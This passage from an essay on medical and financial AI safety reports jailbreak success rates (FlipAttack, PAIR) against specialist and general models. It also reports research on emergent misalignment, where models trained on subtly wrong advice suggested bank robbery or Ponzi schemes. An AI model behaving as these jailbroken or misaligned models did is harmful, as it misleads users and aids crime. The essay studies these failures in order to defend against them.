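XuanYuan's average was lower than that of every general model except Llama 3, and Hou and colleagues suggest that financial training may have helped. But most of the difference comes from FlipAttack. On the other two attacks alone, XuanYuan's average is 83.0%, close to Qwen's 85.7%. Hou and colleagues think that XuanYuan treated FlipAttack prompts mainly as a text-reversal task and missed the request inside them, which would reflect limited skill rather than caution.

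Hou and colleagues also used PAIR on GPT-5.1, with 25 requests from each category. PAIR succeeded on 35.3% of requests about crimes and 66.7% of those about ethical violations. Llama 3 was also weaker on ethics in English, at 40.6% compared with 32.3% for crimes, though the other open models were weaker on crimes. Models that are better at refusing to help with crime may therefore still help an adviser act against a client's interests. The jailbreak test in *FinTrust* (2025) could not detect this weakness because it covers only ten kinds of illegal activity.

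### A question about a lethal dose

Suppose a pharmacist and an anonymous user both ask a medical model how much paracetamol would kill an adult. The pharmacist needs the figures, including how liver disease changes them, to review a prescription. The anonymous user's reason for asking is unknown.

A simple calculation shows why one refusal setting can't suit both. Let *p* be the probability that a user would do harm with a full answer, *H* the size of that harm, and *L* the loss from refusing a legitimate user. Refusing is better than answering in full when

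*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*H* + *L*)

If *H* is 1,000 times *L*, the cut-off is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Suppose the risk is 0.001% for verified pharmacists and 0.5% for anonymous users. The model should then give the figure to the pharmacists and withhold it from the anonymous users. A component that receives only the question can't distinguish between the two groups.

A flat refusal isn't a good response to the anonymous user either. A person who has taken too much paracetamol can feel well at first and still suffer fatal liver damage, so a parent who gets only an apology might wait too long to get help. A better response would leave out the lethal dose, say that anyone who may have taken too much needs emergency help immediately, and give a crisis line number.

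General refusal training can also miss dangerous requests. A user might write that the normal dose has stopped working and ask how many more tablets to take. This looks nothing like a request for a weapon, and a specialist model could answer it as a routine question about pain relief. Even human reviewers have trouble assessing such answers. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) acknowledges that it takes judgment to distinguish general educational information from guidance that someone could act on.

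### A question about splitting payments

A compliance officer designing a fraud alert at an American bank might ask a finance model how criminals split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A general safety component may well refuse the question because it mentions criminals.

A client with $45,000 in cash from selling a vintage car asks whether making five deposits of $9,000 would save him paperwork. His question contains no alarming words, and a helpful model might draw up a timetable. But splitting deposits to avoid the bank's report on large cash transactions is a crime in the United States, even if the money was earned legally. The general component would have blocked the investigator and helped the client commit an offence.

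Refusing the client would be only slightly better, because he might go ahead without learning why he shouldn't. The model should explain that the report is routine, that splitting the money to avoid it is illegal, and that he can deposit it all at once. Unlike a general refusal, this answer requires knowledge of banking law.

### Training from a written policy

A bank usually has written rules long before it has thousands of examples of good and bad answers. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train a model directly from these rules. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. The method then uses two copies of the model being aligned, a teacher with the policy in its prompt and a student without it.

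Many of the generated requests are useless for training because the student already handles them well. The method therefore gives each request *x* a score:

*s*(*x*) = ℓ(*y*_S) − ℓ(*y*_T)

Here *y*_S is the student's own response, *y*_T is the teacher's, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student assigns to a response. If both copies refuse a request for stolen card numbers, with ℓ values of −0.5 for the student's refusal and −0.6 for the teacher's, the score is only 0.1. A request to hide an adviser's commission might give −0.4 for the student's helpful reply and −2.1 for the teacher's refusal, a score of 1.7. Training keeps the requests with the highest scores, so it concentrates on harms that the model's general safety training has missed.

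The student then writes its own responses to the selected requests. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards those the teacher would give with the policy in its prompt. Afterwards, the student should follow the policy even when the prompt does not include it.

Wu and colleagues tested this on the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 7B. GUARDSET-X is another collection of requests based on written policies. The harmfulness scores run from 1 to 5, and lower scores are safer.

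| Measure | Before | After PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Finance: harmfulness on GUARDSET-X | 4.29 | 2.21 |
| Finance: harmfulness on TRIDENT | 1.93 | 1.13 |
| Finance: benign requests answered | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Finance: accuracy on FinanceBench | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| Medicine: harmfulness on MedSafetyBench | 1.75 | 1.10 |
| Medicine: accuracy on MedQA | 58.9% | 57.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on safe example answers was much more damaging in finance, lowering FinanceBench accuracy to 35.3% and the share of benign requests answered to 85.6%. PolicyAlign also gave the best results on *CARES* among the methods compared. *CARES* includes harmless prompts, and the judge sorted responses into acceptance, caution and refusal, so refusing every prompt would not have scored well.

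The scores before training are just as relevant to premise 4. The same general chat model looked fairly safe in finance on TRIDENT, where it scored 1.93, but very unsafe on GUARDSET-X, where it scored 4.29. A firm that ran only TRIDENT might conclude that general refusal was enough. Even after PolicyAlign, the model still gave a good deal of harmful help on GUARDSET-X, where it scored 2.21.

Wu and colleagues started from a general chat model, so the method still needs testing on a model trained for finance or medicine. The teacher is also the same model with a policy to read, so it can't teach distinctions that the model misses in the text. Wu and colleagues note that real policies may be long, ambiguous or overlapping. The model had answered nearly every benign finance request before training, which suggests that few of those requests were as difficult as the compliance officer's.

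A firm can also put its policy in the prompt instead of training the model on it. Hou and colleagues wrote a prompt called Fin-Guard that lists their 14 categories of misconduct. On Chinese requests, it lowered the PAIR attack's success rate from 81.7% to 47.7% against Qwen2.5 32B, but only from 90.1% to 72.2% against GLM-4. Neither Fin-Guard nor two general defensive prompts stopped FlipAttack.

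### Guard models that know the vocabulary

A general guard model can miss a harmful request if it can't interpret the specialist vocabulary. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, give the example of a user who asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding a large one makes the asset look safer than it is.

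Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms in finance, medicine and law from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote harmful requests around each term, along with harmless ones on the same sensitive subjects. Three other language models labelled the requests, and at least two had to agree on the category of harm. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter guard model on about 20,000 of these specialised examples and 37,000 general ones.

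They measured success with the F1 score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of flagged items that are really harmful and *R* is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. The table gives the scores as percentages on their own test.

| Guard | Finance requests | Medical requests | Finance responses | Medical responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
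| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 87.6 | 81.9 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 82.4 | 62.8 |
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 96.7 | 86.2 |

Across all three fields, ExpGuard scored 93.3 on requests, while WildGuard, a general guard of the same size, scored 84.4. When Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard without the specialised examples, its score fell to 85.3, so domain data explains nearly all of its lead. On responses, the specialised examples raised the score only from 92.0 to 92.7. A harmful answer usually states explicitly what the user should do, which may let a guard detect harm that it would have missed in the request.

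Choi and colleagues built the test in the same way as the training data, which favours their guard. People with banking experience checked the financial labels and agreed closely with the language models, but no doctor or lawyer checked the others. Some labels are also debatable. One request labelled harmful is for advice on profiting from arbitrage betting, which means placing bets with several bookmakers so that every outcome pays. Many bookmakers forbid it, but it is often legal and makes a good exercise in probability, so a guard trained on this label could block a mathematics student.

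ExpGuard judges only the text, so it can't treat a pharmacist differently from an anonymous user who sends the same question.

### Different refusals for verified professionals

*PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of different users asking the same question. The provider checks a professional's credentials and then runs the model with an adapter that relaxes refusals in one authorised field. Someone who only types "I am a pharmacist" gets the standard model. The adapter stays on the provider's systems, and the user can only send requests.

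The researchers tested this with expert questions on chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. When chemistry was authorised, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model refused 7.2% of the chemistry questions, down from 96.4%. It still refused 97.7% of general harmful requests, down from 99.3%, and its general ability barely changed.

Authorising one subject also lowered refusals in others. Authorising chemistry lowered refusals in biology from 93.3% to 75.2%, and authorising cybersecurity lowered refusals of general harmful requests to 85.2%. A hospital that gave its toxicologists such an adapter would need to test which other requests the model no longer refused. It would also have to protect their accounts, because anyone using their logins would get the relaxed model.

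These experiments don't cover finance or everyday medicine. A user's credentials are also not enough to decide whether a model should help, because many of TRIDENT's requests would come from real doctors or investment advisers who want to break their own profession's rules. A licence is a good reason to answer a question about lethal doses, but it doesn't justify helping its holder alter a patient's record. A firm would have to relax refusals of requests for information while keeping refusals of requests for help with misconduct, and both kinds of request can occur in the same field.

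### Whether harmlessness stays separate

All of these replies add knowledge of the field to the safety component, but they put it in different places.

| Reply | Source of domain knowledge | Where the safety ends up | Replaceable on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | The firm's written rules | Text added to each request | Yes |
| PolicyAlign | Written rules, as the model understands them | The model's ordinary weights | No |
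| ExpGuard | Technical terms and labelled examples | A separate guard model | Yes |
| PALETTE | Examples from each field, plus credential checks | An adapter that relaxes existing refusals | Yes |

*SafeMed-R1* (2026) makes safety part of the medical model's own training. Its developers used about 10,000 adversarial medical questions in Chinese, including requests for unauthorised prescriptions and attempts to make the model act as a doctor. They trained it to recognise a user's intent as well as to refuse.

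Harmlessness can therefore remain a separate component, but in medicine and finance that component needs domain knowledge. A general component is a reasonable choice for a mathematics tutor. For a financial adviser, it would probably stop open requests for help with fraud but miss an unsuitable recommendation. The specialist model may already interpret financial terms such as "haircut" correctly, but the harmlessness component needs separate training to do the same, so the firm pays for some of the domain training twice.

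Adding that knowledge also makes the component harder to reuse. One ExpGuard model can protect any number of specialist models in its three fields, whatever their weights, but Choi and colleagues have not tested it in other fields. The knowledge can also go out of date when rules change. If a regulator lowered the threshold for reporting cash deposits, a bank could edit a prompt the same day, while a guard or a model trained on the old threshold would need new training examples and further testing.

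## Harmful answers to harmless questions

In the 2024 experiment by Wang and colleagues, the medical model with InferAligner gave no harmful answers to harmful requests, but it got 57.3% of its exam questions wrong. InferAligner's gate stays closed on ordinary questions, so the method left the model's accuracy unchanged and could not correct those mistakes.

The most serious objection to supplying harmlessness separately is that, in medicine and finance, much of the harm a model can do comes from wrong or badly judged answers to legitimate questions. Accuracy is therefore part of safety in these fields, and a component that only recognises harmful requests would not prevent this harm.

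As a rough calculation, suppose again that a hospital's model receives 10,000 questions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Without protection, Wang and colleagues' medical model gave harmful answers to 31.6% of plainly worded harmful requests, which would mean about three a day. For legitimate questions, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a test by Draelos and colleagues in which four general models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. Even 5% would mean about 500 unsafe answers a day, so a perfect gate would prevent fewer than 1% of all unsafe answers.

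Misuse would do as much harm as error only if each answer to a harmful request did about 160 times as much damage, on average, as each unsafe answer to a patient. That is possible, since helping a poisoner could lead to a death, while many patients who get bad advice ignore it or recover anyway. The ratio also depends on the assumed number of harmful requests. But an attack success rate covers only a small part of what a medical model does.

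### Errors and omissions in medical advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of harm in *First, do NOHARM*. They started with 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice, and edited them to protect the patients' identities. For each case they listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or telling the patient when to come back. Three doctors rated each of the 4,249 actions on a scale from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm).

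One patient was a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted badly to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose and involving her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended continuing with a slower infusion and preventive drugs, which the researchers present as the weaker answer. The question is legitimate and both answers sound careful, so a filter for harmful requests would have nothing to block.

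The researchers published a first version of the study in 2025 and a revision with newer models in 2026. The table gives the share of cases in which the advice contained at least one error that could cause severe harm.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Worst model | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| Always recommending no action | 28.6% | 37% |

The best models seem to have improved a lot, but the two versions are hard to compare exactly because the models and the scoring changed.

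Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 76.6% of severe errors in the first version and over 80% in the revision. The design of the evaluation explains part of this. A reference program that chose actions at random had omissions as 63.9% of its severe errors. The automatic grader in the revision also often counts an action as omitted if the answer only implies it. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues describe their figures as indicators based on their own rubric, not as rates of injury in real clinics.

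The bottom row of the table is evidence against equating safety with refusal. In NOHARM, always recommending no action put more patients at risk of severe harm than any of the models did, and a medical model that refused every question would do about as badly.

*IatroBench* (2026) directly scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. One of its scenarios concerns harm reduction, meaning advice that makes a risky behaviour less dangerous. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 on it over five attempts, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. But GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several emergency scenarios, so a model that gives complete advice in an emergency may still leave out vital information elsewhere.

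Exam scores are a poor guide to harm of this kind. In the first version of NOHARM, the safety score had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 0.64 with LMArena, a ranking based on users' preferences. Squaring those figures shows that each could account for about 37% and 41% of the variation in safety, respectively. MedQA, the exam that Wang and colleagues used, had no significant correlation with safety, although with only about 30 models, the researchers could have missed a moderate one. Still, a developer who raises a model's MedQA score can't assume that its advice has become safer.

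In the paper's first version, ten doctors working without AI scored 9.7 percentage points lower on safety than the best model, so these findings don't mean that patients would be better off without the models. The revision added a randomised study in which 101 doctors wrote plans for six cases each. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often left out appropriate steps that it had suggested.

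### Errors and unsuitable advice in finance

In 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account. ChatGPT didn't notice that the actual allowance was £20,000, and gave confident advice that could have led the customer to break tax rules. This was one of 40 consumer questions that Which? put to six AI tools, and the answers included inaccurate, unclear and risky advice.

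The closest financial counterpart to NOHARM comes from Saturn, a company that supplies AI to financial advice firms. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that Saturn put 121 questions to 17 current models, five times each. On average, 43% of answers were fully correct, compared with 12% on hard questions, which involved several interacting tax rules. The best model, Claude Opus 5, got 61% of all questions right.

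Omissions were again the main problem. Of the failed answers, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Invented rules accounted for 6.1%.

Saturn's 57% failure rate is not a rate of harm, because Saturn failed any answer that lacked a required figure, rule, warning or deadline, and its customers compete with free chatbots. The rate also doesn't distinguish a missing detail from a mistake that could cost someone a pension. The seven-point scale in *Safe for Whom?* (2025) could help. It rates bankruptcy as 6 and complete financial ruin as 7, the same as death.

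Evidence of actual losses is limited. PBS News' *take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 19% of 2,000 American adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a commercial platform for professional services, and the losses were self-reported.

Financial advice can also be bad when every fact in it is correct. Suitability rules require an adviser to consider a client's whole situation, including age, income and when the client will need the money. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and used simpler statistical models to work out which details drove the recommendations. They measured how concentrated the influence was with

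FC = Σ *sⱼ*²

where *sⱼ* is the share of influence that belongs to detail *j*. Five equally influential details give a score of 0.2. One detail with 80% of the influence and four with 5% each give 0.65. GPT-4o scored 0.78 when deciding how much to put into shares, mainly because it relied on the client's stated tolerance for risk. Across most of the models, that one answer accounted for 57% to 88% of the influence. GPT-5.4 took more account of age and timing.

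But people don't answer the risk question consistently. In an American survey, 41% of households gave a different answer two years later. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, described 800 of the surveyed households to seven current models, changing only that answer. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model.

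Some movement is reasonable, since a changed answer may reflect a real change of mind. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much weight it deserves with

*λ* = (*ρ* − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between people's first and second answers and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that the client's other details predict. With *ρ* at 0.47 and *R*² at 0.21, *λ* is 0.33. If a client's age and finances suggest a risk level of 2 and she answers 4, the best estimate of her real attitude is therefore about 2.7.

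Warning the models in general terms that the answer was unreliable worked poorly. Some gave steadier advice, but clients who had refused to take any risk were now advised to put 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Asking one clarifying question worked far better. In a scripted test where the client then corrected a mistaken answer, the average change in the recommendation fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. Bakshi and colleagues did not measure whether clients lost money, and they don't argue that the models advise worse than people.

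The advice may help most people. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, collected prompts from about 1,000 Americans and simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice throughout their lives. Most would come closer to what standard economic theory recommends. Nearly all would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and they would hold diversified funds instead of individual shares or cryptocurrency. The advice was weaker after a job loss, when it called for sharp spending cuts even from people with enough savings to avoid them. Someone with a good human adviser might gain nothing, but many users would otherwise get no advice at all.

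### When the training data is wrong

A model trained on bad advice in one field may start to behave badly in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Their 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, but 99% of their answers were coherent, so training had not simply broken the models.

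The training examples need not look malicious. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a financial dataset whose answers recommend investing emergency savings in volatile assets, borrowing to speculate, or concentrating savings in one risky opportunity. A firm could find similar advice in old marketing material or on an investment forum.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, personal finance and mathematics, and used GPT-4o to help write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers caused none. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. A model trained only on wrong advice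 about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

A filter that looks for harmful requests is poorly suited to preventing harmful answers to harmless questions, since a user who says they need money has asked for nothing harmful. A guard model that checks answers would probably block a suggestion to rob a bank, but it might well miss a subtly wrong dose.

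Earlier safety training didn't protect the model either. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But in a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, models without safety training became much more misaligned than models with it.

To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into separate features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, normally responds to text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate a character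 who would give such advice and who also behaves badly in other ways.

### How much bad data it takes

Real medical datasets contain both correct and wrong answers. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. The toxic persona feature had already become more active at 5%, when ordinary tests still detected no misalignment. A hospital with access to a model's activations could use such a feature as an early warning.

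Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data seems to weaken the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on half UltraChat conversations and half bad medical, financial or sports advice. Only one, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, showed clear misalignment, which appeared in 18% of its answers. Wang and colleagues (2024) also trained their specialist models on UltraChat conversations, which may have partly protected the models from flawed examples.

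The risk depends on which bad examples are in the training data as well as their proportion. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the bad examples led to misalignment in up to 60% of answers, while another selection of the same size led to 20%. The position of an error may matter too. Paramkusham's misleading statements may have done no consistent damage because most were in the questions, and the answers the models learned to give usually stayed correct.

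### Correcting the data and steering the model

A developer could try to correct a misaligned specialist model with a steering vector from its aligned parent, much as InferAligner does. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested this with a vector for honesty. Training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Two versions of the steering lowered the rate only to 24.2% and 20.8%, even though the steered model scored higher on an honesty test than the model had before this training.

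Retraining on good data has worked better. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after learning to write insecure code, and trained it on correct examples for 35 steps. Secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and correct health advice to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples can apparently stop bad behaviour from spreading without fully correcting the original fault. A bank that retrained its model on general examples might therefore see a good score on a general safety test while the model continued to recommend risky investments.

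*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared two ways of cleaning a medical dataset before training. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with correct ones reduced misalignment by about a third and also improved the model's answers to new medical questions. Deleting the same examples had little measurable effect. For a model that was already misaligned, a short round of training on corrected medical answers worked better than training on the same amount of general conversation. Corrections written to sound like a careful, harm-avoiding assistant had no measurable benefit over plain ones.

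### Dividing the work

Supporters of separation can reply that a safety component should not be faulted for failing at a job it was never meant to do. Wang and colleagues state that their work concerns only the harmlessness aspect of alignment, and they test it with requests from people who want to do harm. On this view, accuracy, good data and calibration (matching confidence to accuracy) belong to domain training, not to a guard model.

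This is a fair defence of InferAligner, and it matches how some developers already test their models. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test for AI investment advisers, gives each answer one score for compliance, which it must pass, and another for accuracy. Yet the compliance check covers invented product facts and encouragement to take unsuitable risks, as well as coercion and promises of guaranteed returns. A judge needs to know about the product and the client to detect the first two, so the compliance score partly measures accuracy.

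The reply also depends on domain training to remove the harm that the safety component leaves behind. Ordinary domain training is meant to raise exam scores, which are a poor measure of harmful omissions. It can also make a model less truthful, as it did for Gemma in Paramkusham's healthcare and finance experiments. If the safety team measures refusals and the domain team measures exam accuracy, neither will notice when a model fails to recommend an urgent scan.

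In mathematics, the division between harmlessness and helpfulness works well. A wrong solution to an equation is usually a failure of skill, and a student or a computer can check it. There are two main exceptions. One is a calculation someone will act on, such as a dose. The other is training data with wrong answers, which caused misalignment in mathematics as it did in the other fields.

Finance is a mixed case. Tax limits and other facts fit well in domain training or a search tool that looks up current rules. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), which presents an 8-billion-parameter personal finance model, reports that errors were most common in heavily regulated subjects such as tax and insurance. Answers could address the user's situation and still get the facts wrong. Suitability is harder to assign to either domain training or safety training. The most effective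 remedy in Bakshi and colleagues' experiment was asking the client a question, but neither refusal training nor a test of financial sentiment rewards a model for doing that.

Separating harmlessness from helpfulness works least well in medicine, because a safety component that makes the model hold back can cause the omissions that do most of the severe harm. A separate component can still help if it checks the advice as well as the request. In the first version of NOHARM, a second and third model reviewed the advice and revised it to reduce harm, and the best teams of three scored 8.0 points higher on safety than the best single models. In the paper's revised version, teams did not always improve on a single model, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. A hospital could therefore keep its safety check separate from its specialist model, but a small general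 guard model would be a poor choice.
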